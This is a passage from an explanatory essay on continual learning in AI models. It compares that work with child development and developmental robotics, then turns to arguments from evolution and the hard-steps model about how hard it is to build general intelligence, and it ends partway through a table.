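Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that people and models differ in degree. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning on the job held models back in most useful work, including programming. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, replied that he expected developers to begin with crude weekly fine-tuning on real work, then move to daily updates, and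 find better methods later. He gave even odds of success by the end of 2028.

Others doubt that models need a new way of learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress, and has argued that models could transform the world without continual learning.

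Much of this disagreement is about whether notes and long contexts can substitute for changes to the weights. The definition of AGI requires a machine to learn new tasks, but not to store what it learns in any particular place. A fair test would give a system with frozen weights and good notes the same job as a new employee, and compare them after six months. If the system kept up with the employee, the weights wouldn't need to change. If it stayed at the level of a well-briefed beginner, Patel and Sutskever would be right about the obstacle.

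By early October 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true. No leading model was known to keep updating its weights as people used it, and the problem was still attracting new companies and research. In late September, *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, described continual learning as a bet by Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, and a co-founder of OpenAI, which a Chinese team was now making too. Two weeks earlier, 雷峰网's *强化学习大本营新作* had presented a University of Alberta method to address the old problem of forgetting earlier learning when learning something new. Patel had forecast that developers would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The first forecast is easy to meet, because a company can give that name to any improved memory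 feature, and it is too early to judge the second.

### Starting again each time

Developers can avoid most of these problems by discarding the old network and training a new one from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data. Because it replays all the old data alongside the new, training can find weights that suit all the tasks jointly, as (3, −1) does in the example. The new network also starts with fresh weights, so it has not lost any plasticity.

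Retraining from scratch repeats a great deal of work. Suppose the original data take 100 units of computing and each month's new data take one more. Retraining every month for a year would use 1,278 units to absorb 12 units' worth of new data. Retraining once at the end of the year would use 112, but the model would be up to a year out of date in the meantime. Developers can save money by continuing to train the old model on a mixture of old and new data, at some risk of forgetting.

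Fixed weights also have a safety advantage. A developer can test a model once before releasing it, whereas a model that changes every day would need testing every day. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Goodhart adds that the model could behave differently for different users.

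Periodic retraining largely removes the danger that a new stage will undo an earlier one, provided the old data are still available. Developers then carry over mostly data and methods from one generation to the next, much as Turing's experimenter would teach one child machine and then try another. They can also train a new model on an old one's answers, which preserves some of the old model's skills without reusing its weights.

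Periodic retraining doesn't let the finished machine learn for itself. A model that works in one office for a month may see only a few hundred examples of what the people there want, and nobody will retrain a large model for that. Patel reports a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge for combining retraining with learning on the job. Many copies would learn separately in their jobs, and a central model would then absorb, in batches, what they had learned. The central model could use replay and retraining, but each copy would still have to learn from a few examples without losing what it already knew.

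## What does child development show?

Children start with few abilities and become generally intelligent through years of experience and teaching. A machine with a suitable starting point and education might do the same. Turing's proposal for a child machine rested on this comparison, as does much current research. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contrasts current models, which learn essentially nothing after release, with toddlers, who switch freely between watching others, trying things out and following instructions.

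The comparison supports staged construction only if stages help children learn, and if a machine can have whatever else children depend on.

### Do children develop in stages?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the best-known account of childhood as a series of stages:

| Approximate age | Stage | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Sensorimotor | Learning that hidden objects still exist |
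| 2–7 | Preoperational | Using words and pretend play to stand for absent things |
| 7–11 | Concrete operational | Reasoning logically about things within reach |
| From 11 | Formal operational | Reasoning about hypotheses and abstractions |

Piaget thought that all children go through these stages in the same order because each one builds on the last. Children fit new experiences into ideas they already have, which he called assimilation, and change the ideas when the fit is too poor, which he called accommodation. Eventually the changes reorganize the child's whole way of thinking, and a new stage begins. Language models do something like assimilation. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes evidence that a model learns new facts much more efficiently when they relate to facts it has already learned.

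In one of Piaget's tests, an experimenter pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one, and children under about seven usually say there is now more water. Children typically realize at about six that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number, but only at about nine that reshaping a lump of clay doesn't change its weight. If a new stage reorganized all of a child's thinking, a child who understood one of these facts should soon understand the others. Piaget knew about such gaps, but his theory never explained them well.

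Piaget's tests could also underestimate what children knew. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a naughty toy bear disturb the counters, instead of an adult moving them on purpose. Many more children between four and six then gave the right answer, perhaps because they had taken an adult's deliberate action as a hint that something important had changed. A misleading test can make an ability seem to develop later and more suddenly than it really does. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect with language models.

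Robert Siegler found that children move gradually from one way of thinking to another. Average solution times had suggested that young children add by counting up from the larger number, so that for 2 + 6 they count "seven, eight". When Siegler asked children how they had solved each problem, he found that they sometimes did this, but also counted from one, remembered answers, broke problems into easier ones or guessed. A child who discovered a better method went on using the old ones for weeks. Siegler compared development to overlapping waves, in which each strategy becomes more common and then less so. Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network also kept its memorized answers while its general method was developing.

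Dynamic systems theory, which Esther Thelen and Linda Smith applied to children, explains sudden changes without a programme of stages. Newborns make stepping movements when held upright, but they stop at about two months and start again towards the end of the first year. Thelen and her colleagues found that babies who had stopped stepping started again when their legs were in water, and that small weights on the legs reduced stepping in babies who still did it. Stepping probably disappears because babies' legs gain fat faster than muscle and gradually become too heavy to lift when upright, rather than because the maturing brain suppresses the reflex, as psychologists used to think.

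A child's visible stages may therefore be by-products of gradual change, like the stages in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. If so, a builder who copied their order and timing would gain nothing. But children's bodies impose some real stages. Dupoux and colleagues note that newborns see poorly and move many muscles together, so they have less to learn at first, and that sharper sight and finer control come later.

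Some evidence suggests that blurry early vision can help later face recognition. Children who have congenital cataracts removed late begin to see with sharper vision than newborns have, and they often have lasting trouble recognizing faces. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on blurred faces and then on sharp ones recognized faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained only on sharp ones. But early blur did lasting damage to Achille's networks, so the benefit must depend on the task, how strong the blur is, and how long it lasts. The cataract cases are hard to interpret because the children had also missed months or years of sight.

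### The vocabulary spurt

Many children learn their first words slowly and then speed up at around 18 months, which looks like the start of a new stage. Bob McMurray showed in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007) that the speed-up needs no special cause, though psychologists have proposed some, such as the discovery that everything has a name.

In McMurray's model, a child learns all words at the same time. Each word gains points at a constant rate, and the child knows the word when it has enough points. Harder words need more points. The way the child learns doesn't change, and knowing one word doesn't help with learning another.

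Suppose a child is learning 10,000 words whose difficulties follow a bell curve, so that the average word takes 48 months, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The number of words known at age *t* is then

N(t) = 10,000 × Φ((t − 48) / 12)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Age in months | Words known | New words in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 11 |
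| 18 | 62 | 49 |
| 24 | 228 | 166 |
| 30 | 668 | 440 |
| 36 | 1,587 | 919 |

Learning accelerates because few words are very easy and many are moderately hard, so more and more words reach their thresholds each month. If difficulties were spread evenly from 0 to 96 months, the child would learn about 104 words every month, with no spurt.

McMurray's model shows that a spurt in word learning is poor evidence for a special mechanism, though children may still have one. In 2002 Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of several categories of object that differed in shape. The children began to pay more attention to shape when they heard a new name, and outside the laboratory they learned object names faster than untrained children did. So learning early words can make later ones easier to learn, which is the effect a builder wants from a stage. This effect could add to the spurt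 that the model predicts.

Likewise, if an AI model is learning thousands of skills in parallel, the number it has mastered can rise faster and faster without any change in how it learns. An accelerating score on a broad collection of tests is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached a new stage.

### Robots that develop

Developmental robotics began as an attempt to give something like Turing's child machine a body. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Juyang Weng and colleagues contrasted this with the usual approach, in which an engineer studies a task and writes a program for it. They wanted engineers to write a developmental program without knowing what tasks the robot would face. The robot would learn from its own senses and actions, with people teaching it as they would a child.

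A robot without a set task needs some reason to do one thing rather than another. Rewarding it for surprise is an obvious choice, but then it may watch television static forever, because static is always unpredictable. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007) rewarded learning progress instead, meaning the recent fall in the robot's prediction error. The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference:

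| Activity | Earlier error | Present error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hitting a toy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A robot that seeks progress in its predictions hits a toy until it can predict what will happen, then moves on. Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects to bite and hit. It began with unorganized movements, then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, and later directed its actions at suitable objects. The researchers had not scheduled these phases, but they had supplied the basic movements and simple detectors for the results of those movements, so the robot learned when to use the movements, not how to make them.

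Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) went further by combining curiosity with language in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, which *Science Advances* published in July 2026. Their simulated robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It received commands such as "push red pillar left", built from six verbs, six colours and five objects. The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

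The robot earned rewards for carrying out the command, for varying its movements and for curiosity. The curiosity reward was larger when an observation changed the robot's estimate of its situation more, as measured by the KL divergence between its estimates before and after the observation. A simulated tutor also told the robot whenever it achieved one of the possible goals, even one that nobody had asked for.

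After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the commands they had not practised, compared with 41 per cent for robots without curiosity. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity roughly halved the training time but did not enable anything that longer training could not achieve.

The robots learned the practised commands first and only later carried out new combinations of the same words. This progress from rote learning to general use fits the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of children's language, in which children first use each verb in a few fixed ways. The experiment is also a small test of whether separate gains combine. With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three objects, success on new commands fell to 29 per cent. Those robots practised only 16 commands, so the experiment doesn't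 separate the effect of a richer vocabulary from that of more varied practice.

Tinker and colleagues also expected simple actions to come before complex ones, but found only partial support for this. Pushing left and right came later. The other four actions developed at about the same speed, even though touching the top of an object seems harder than looking at it.

In another experiment they swapped the meanings of two commands. To obey "watch magenta pillar" the robot had to go near the green pole, and to obey "be near green pole" it had to watch the magenta pillar. Nine of the ten robots did fairly well on these commands at first, then worse, and finally better than before. Without the swap, all ten improved steadily. Halfway through training, the network grouped the exceptional "watch" command with the ordinary "watch" commands, and by the end it had moved it to the "be near" group.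 The robots' final scores on the exceptions averaged only 51 per cent and ranged from 5 to 90.

Children follow a similar U-shaped path with irregular verbs. They say "went", then "goed" after learning the regular ending, and then "went" again. David Rumelhart and James McClelland reproduced this with a neural network in 1986. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network's decline came when Rumelhart and McClelland abruptly added hundreds of mostly regular verbs to its training. The Okinawa robots had the same set of commands throughout, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

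A U-shaped curve complicates testing between stages. A builder who saw the score on an old skill fall might return to an earlier checkpoint, even though the network was learning the general rule it needed. Catastrophic forgetting causes a similar initial drop. The builder could distinguish the two by checking whether performance improves on new cases of the same kind while it falls on the old exceptions, and whether the exceptions recover with continued practice.

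The robots achieved these results in a very small world. Tinker and colleagues say that their robots lack the months of movement and social contact that precede a child's first words, and that learning over 60,000 trials is slow. The study shows that some patterns in child development can arise from general learning methods, but gives little indication of how much a robot could learn with those methods in a real home.

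### Learning from what one child saw and heard

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, and covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024).

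The network converted pictures and utterances into lists of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when a picture and an utterance had occurred together, and less alike when they had not. Many pairs were misleading. In one, the child was looking at a shape sorter while a parent said, "You like the string."

In a test with four pictures from the child's own surroundings, the network chose the one that matched a given word about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored about 67 per cent. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the network trained on the child's data scored only about 35 per cent. It received the speech as written words, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound.

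*The Richness of Experience*, a March 2026 preprint from Princeton University, starts from audio recordings made by the First 1,000 Days project. According to *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), the project recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) selected eight of the children, each with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech containing 6 to 27 million words. They trained a separate network on each child's recordings, day by day, in the original order.

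One part of the network divided the sound into 20-millisecond units and sorted them into 512 kinds. Another part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned when the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. After training, the networks had units corresponding to 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English and had learned thousands of words.

The amount of speech made a large and uneven difference. For the child whom the researchers call Coral, they used a standard checklist of 649 early words:

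| Share of the daily speech used | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 80 |
| 70% | About 90% as many as with all the speech |
| 100% | Nearly all |

Hearing each day's speech once was not enough either. At the end of each day the network went over earlier speech, with recent days more likely to come up, and it needed about 25 to 30 passes in total. This is replay, the remedy for forgetting described earlier, but here it also gave the network more training. If a child heard eight hours of speech a day, 25 passes would mean the first hearing plus 192 hours of replay every night. Animals' brains replay experiences much faster than they happened, but that doesn't show that a child's brain repeats so much speech.

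On average, the networks reached each vocabulary milestone within about 22 days of the child. Raviv and colleagues present this as evidence that their model captures individual differences, but part of the match comes from fitting the model to the child's own progress. They set the number of updates per hour from the age at which each child understood 50 words, and the schedule for learning sequences from the age at which the child knew about half the checklist. They then chose the amount of replay that best matched the child's progress. A stronger test would choose these settings using only data from a child's first year, then predict the child's progress in the second.

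The recordings were also cleaner than what the children heard. To remove noise and overlapping voices, the researchers transcribed the speech and had a computer read it aloud in a few clear voices. Raviv and colleagues' networks also learned words only as sounds. They could predict the sound of "ball" but didn't link it to the object. Vong and colleagues' network did learn meanings, but only for words that someone had already separated.

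BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much grammar a model can learn from at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of about 89. It scored only about 58 per cent on a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and people, where guessing gives 50. In the first year, many entrants tried training with a curriculum, with little success.

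EgoBabyVLM, a challenge from researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions, tests how well AI models learn from about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The Turkish newspaper article *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor* reports that methods that do well on tidy data fell far short of expectations on this footage. The BabyLM scores are consistent with the view of MIT's Joshua Tenenbaum, cited in the same article, that current designs can learn grammar from little data but get stuck on common sense, physical reasoning and social relationships.

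Together these studies weaken the claim that children need inborn knowledge of language to learn words, but they provide less evidence about how children actually learn them. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review of models that learn from speech, found that none of the models directly implements a specific theory of early language development.

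### What a newborn already has

Children may also begin with knowledge or abilities that these networks lack. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems for understanding objects, actions, numbers, places and other people. For example, infants expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path and not to pass through other objects.

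The evidence comes mainly from how long infants look at things. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, a screen swung upwards and hid a box behind it. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen kept turning through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped. This suggests that they knew the box was still there, months before infants pass Piaget's test of searching for a hidden object. Critics reply that infants may simply look longer at a screen that moves further.

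Knowledge that appears early isn't necessarily inborn, because even a young infant has had experience. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues in Dublin scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures. According to Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought*, the infants' brain activity already differed between categories such as cats, trees and shopping carts. A category for shopping carts can't be inborn, so this result may show fast learning, an inborn sensitivity to certain shapes, or both.

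Researchers can control an animal's experience from the start of its life. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised newly hatched chicks without letting them see one object hide another. When a familiar object then disappeared behind one of two screens, the chicks searched behind the screen that was large enough to hide it. They had not learned this from examples, so evolution can evidently supply useful expectations about objects.

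Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour depends on such inborn structure. He also pointed out that a "genomic bottleneck" limits this structure, because the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. At 2 bits per letter, the genome holds about 6 billion bits. With nearly 100 billion nerve cells, naming the target of each connection would take about 37 bits, and a full wiring list would need some 600,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Zador thinks this limit favours wiring rules that are useful in many situations.

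Zador and colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), a small network generated the weights of another that was often hundreds of times larger. Before any training of its own, the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one. On harder problems, it also learned related tasks faster.

The genome's limited capacity is partly encouraging for anyone trying to build AGI. Everything a newborn inherits through its genes fits into about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. But a short program can be very hard to find, and Turing recognized that the argument for a child machine is weaker if the newborn brain contains intricate mechanisms.

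Dupoux and colleagues observe that no animal starts from random weights. An earlier stage of training can likewise give a machine a better starting state for a later one. For example, a network trained on large amounts of video may already make useful predictions about objects when a robot's training begins. The child-trained networks show how far learning can go without such a start, so their results may understate what staged construction could do.

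### Bodies, teachers and the amount of data

Children also choose much of what they learn from. Dupoux and colleagues describe experiments in which infants preferred scenes of medium complexity to very simple or very complicated ones, so they create a kind of curriculum for themselves. A video from a camera worn on a child's head shows the results of these choices, but a network that learns from the video can't make choices of its own, such as turning a toy round to see the back.

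Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked and moved the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens developed normal reactions, such as reaching out a paw when someone lowered them towards a surface. The carried kittens did not at first, but developed them after about two days of moving freely. The kittens needed to move on their own to connect sight with movement, but this doesn't show that every kind of intelligence requires action.

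Teaching can make learning easier too. Adults name what a child is looking at, repeat themselves and correct mistakes. How much they do this varies greatly. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) found that young Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico were spoken to directly for less than four minutes an hour, yet reached the main speech milestones at about the usual ages. Children may learn a great deal from overhearing others.

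Coral heard about 10 million words a year, or 100 million in ten years at that rate. Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many.

LeCun has often replied that a count of words leaves out most of a child's experience. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, the child has received over 100 trillion bytes through the eyes. That is about twice as much as the text used to train Llama 3, assuming roughly 4 bytes per token. But neighbouring moments of sight are very similar, so much of this data adds little new information. Blind children also learn language well, including how to use words such as "look", so they must either manage without the visual data or get something equivalent through other senses.

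The gap matters most for skills with few recorded examples, such as working with unfamiliar objects or learning one employer's way of doing things, because a machine would have to learn them nearly as efficiently as a person does. Where data are plentiful, the gap doesn't prevent developers from building a model in stages.

### A different order

The human sequence may not be the only route to general intelligence. Children understand as infants that hidden objects still exist, before they can solve mechanical puzzles. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Yijiang Li and colleagues, 2025) found something close to the reverse in 230 models that accept both pictures and text. The models were tested on 12 abilities, from object permanence to mechanical reasoning and tool use.

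The models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones. Larger models were better at the later abilities, but size helped much less with the early ones, and hardly at all with some. This suggests that a machine can acquire abilities in a different order from a child, perhaps because people write many explanations of how machines work but seldom mention that a cup behind a box still exists.

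The later abilities may also be less secure than they look. Li and colleagues altered some questions so that a familiar-looking scene had a different right answer. Many models failed, which suggests that they were relying on superficial cues. This work shows that models can pass some tests of later abilities without the early ones, but it doesn't show that the early ones are unnecessary. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The comparison with infants is also indirect, because answering a written question about a picture is different from showing surprise at a real event.

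The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) that children and current AI systems do different things. She uses three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the traditional tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Gopnik has used this tale before to argue that the apparent intelligence of language models comes largely from the people who write their training text, rate their answers and devise good prompts.

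Her earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy (2023) describes language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already discovered. Children, by contrast, experiment to find out how the world works. In one test, participants had to choose an object to draw a circle with, without a compass. Children and adults usually chose a teapot, which has a round base, over a ruler, which goes with compasses but has no curve to trace. Language models of the time chose the teapot less often.

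The distinction is useful but less sharp than it was. Reinforcement learning lets a model try actions and learn from the results, which is closer to experimenting than to copying. But the people who set up the training still decide which problems the model tries, what counts as success and when to move on, while a child decides much of this alone.

### A controller for learning

Dupoux and colleagues propose to build that independence into the machine. In their design, System A learns by observation, as in predicting the next word of a text, and System B learns by action, as in learning to walk by trial and error.

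Each system could make up for weaknesses in the other. System A, which learns by observation, can't collect the useful data it needs and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B, which learns by acting, can test causes but often needs an enormous number of attempts. System A would give System B a simplified description of the world and predictions of what each action would do. System B would gather new data for System A, such as a view of the back of the toy.

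A third part, System M, would select which kind of learning to use. It would monitor a few signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty and tiredness, and connect or disconnect the other parts accordingly, without processing pictures or movements itself. A robot with an unfamiliar toy might first explore it, then watch a person use it once its own attempts stopped improving, and later replay the day's experiences while its motors were off. System M would replace the fixed sequence of training stages that engineers now design by hand. Dupoux and colleagues suggest making its rules permanent, as they think evolution did with its biological counterpart.

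Researchers have tested parts of the design that Dupoux and colleagues propose. Programs such as MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned model of a game with planning, and MuZero reached superhuman play. Other systems choose their own training examples, adjust the difficulty of their tasks or switch between quick answers and longer search. Engineers set the overall procedure in advance for all of these systems. Nobody has built the complete system, and Dupoux and colleagues call their design "a blueprint".

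Such a system is hard to start because its parts depend on one another. System A needs data that only skilled action can provide, System B needs descriptions that System A has yet to learn, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues want to find a suitable starting state by imitating evolution. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, this would mean running agents through millions of simulated lifetimes and keeping the starting states and controllers that lead to fast, dependable learning. An automatic search would replace the experimenter in Turing's plan, who tries one child machine after another.

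The Princeton study allows a rough estimate of the computing needed. One of Raviv and colleagues' networks took 42 hours on a single processor to process 30 months of speech. A million such childhoods, run as 100 generations of 10,000 networks at a time, would occupy 10,000 processors for 175 days. A large company could afford that. But those networks were trained only on speech from the first years of life. Agents that also had to see, move and deal with other people would need far more computing for each childhood, as well as a simulated world realistic enough for them to learn from.

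## What does the evolution of intelligence show?

A newborn's starting abilities come from evolution, which turned simple nervous systems into human brains without anyone directing it. Many writers have taken this as evidence that engineers can build general intelligence too, just as birds were evidence that heavier-than-air machines could fly.

### The argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from 1976, and the philosopher David Chalmers did so in 2010. Spelled out, the argument is:

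1. Natural selection produced general intelligence in humans.
2. It worked through small inherited changes and had no foresight.
3. Every ancestor had to survive and reproduce, so a route of small, workable steps exists.
4. Evolution did not need extraordinary luck to find such a route.
5. Engineers can plan ahead and learn from failures, so they search more efficiently than evolution.
6. Engineers should therefore be able to build general intelligence at a cost they can afford.

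The existence of people shows that general intelligence is possible and that some series of workable forms leads to it, even if evolution was very unlikely to find that series. How much effort it would take to build general intelligence depends on how lucky evolution was and how much better engineers are at searching than evolution.

The claim about possibility is also narrower than it sounds. Each of our ancestors had to be viable, but not necessarily more intelligent than the last, and some changes may have been harmful when they appeared, as some were in the Avida experiment. Evolution also changed genomes, which build brains that then learn, while gradient descent changes the weights of one network. A route through genomes may therefore have no equivalent in the small downhill steps of gradient descent.

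*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution's success to the conclusion that an intelligent machine is practical to build. The first is that engineers could imitate evolution on a fast enough computer. The second is that, since a blind process succeeded, the problem could be fairly easy, so that some other method will solve it.

### The cost of replaying evolution

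To estimate the computing needed for an imitation, Shulman and Bostrom counted nerve cells, since testing a candidate mind means letting it develop and learn. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each give 10²⁴ neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life, so it needs

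10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ to allow for cruder and more detailed simulated neurons, although the crudest neurons they describe would put the low end at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. Computing power had recently been growing tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would reach only about 10³¹ after a century.

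Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could be small in an abstract test environment and enormous in a realistic one.

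Ajeya Cotra made the best-known later estimate in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. She estimated that animals' nervous systems together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ operations in total. This is within Shulman and Bostrom's range of about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year. Cotra gave her evolution-based estimate only a tenth of the weight in her forecast and relied more on comparisons with the size of a human brain.

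Critics replied that the figure omits the animals' surroundings and covers only one planet's history, when evolution might have needed many planets to produce intelligence once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that we can learn little about how much computing one method needs from how much a very different method uses. Progress since then supports him. The research group Epoch AI put the training of xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 200 trillion times less than Cotra's figure, yet models trained on this scale can already do many things that only people could do before. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her evolutionary figure is best treated as a very loose upper limit on the computing required.

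### Why every civilization sees success

Only planets where evolution produced intelligence contain anyone to ask how much luck that took. Evolution's success on Earth, the one planet whose history we know, therefore doesn't show that it needed little luck. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

On a million planets with life, intelligence might appear on 900,000 if it is easy to evolve, and on one if it is hard. In both cases, every civilization that looks into its own past finds that evolution produced intelligence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Observers could exist on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

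Philosophers' two leading approaches to reasoning in this situation give very different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that group finds that evolution produced intelligence, whether that was easy or hard, so someone who began with even odds on easy and hard should keep them.

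The other approach adds the self-indication assumption, under which people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If every civilization is the same size, the easy hypothesis implies 900,000 times as many such observers, so it becomes 900,000 times as likely. In Shulman and Bostrom's own example, the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and even biological evidence that favoured it by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference.

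That is a strong conclusion to draw from so little biology. The same assumption also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. A forecast about engineering should not depend entirely on this assumption, so the evidence that remains under self-sampling alone also matters.

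### Octopuses and crows

Because of selection effects, observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, whether or not it evolved anywhere else. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar abilities, is therefore better evidence than our own ancestry.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from the earliest nervous systems to animals like these.

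The intelligence of these animals could still have depended on luck in their shared ancestry. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. The methods that crows and octopuses use might also be impossible to extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects.

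No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last steps toward it are hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, by taking over their habitat or driving its closest rivals to extinction.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans took about 4.5 billion years to appear, nearly half of the 10 billion years that the Sun will shine steadily. He saw no reason why the time evolution takes should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer than a planet lasts, then on the few planets where it evolved in time, it would mostly have taken a large part of the time available, as it did on ours.

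Carter concluded that our evolution depended on one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

When we see only successes, the time a hard step took doesn't tell us how hard it was. The economist Robin Hanson explained this with locks. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, one after another, and we hear about it only if all of them open. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will then both have opened within the hour, and each will have taken about the same time to open.

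The same happens on planets. Suppose intelligence requires two steps in order, which would take on average 10 and 1,000 times as long as a planet stays habitable. Both occur in time on only about one planet in 20,000. On those planets they occur, on average, about one third and two thirds of the way through the habitable period. In general, with *n* hard steps and a habitable period *t_h*, the average time of step *m* is

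t_m = m·t_h / (n + 1)

If the appearance of humans was the last hard step, its date gives an estimate of *n*. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) also accounts for the long delays that followed some steps. For example, oxygen built up in the air only about half a billion years after microbes began to produce it. A total delay Δ changes the average time of the last step to (*n·t_h* + Δ)/(*n* + 1).

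| Habitable period (billion years) | Delays (billion years) | Best estimate of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as Carter assumed | 0 | 1 |
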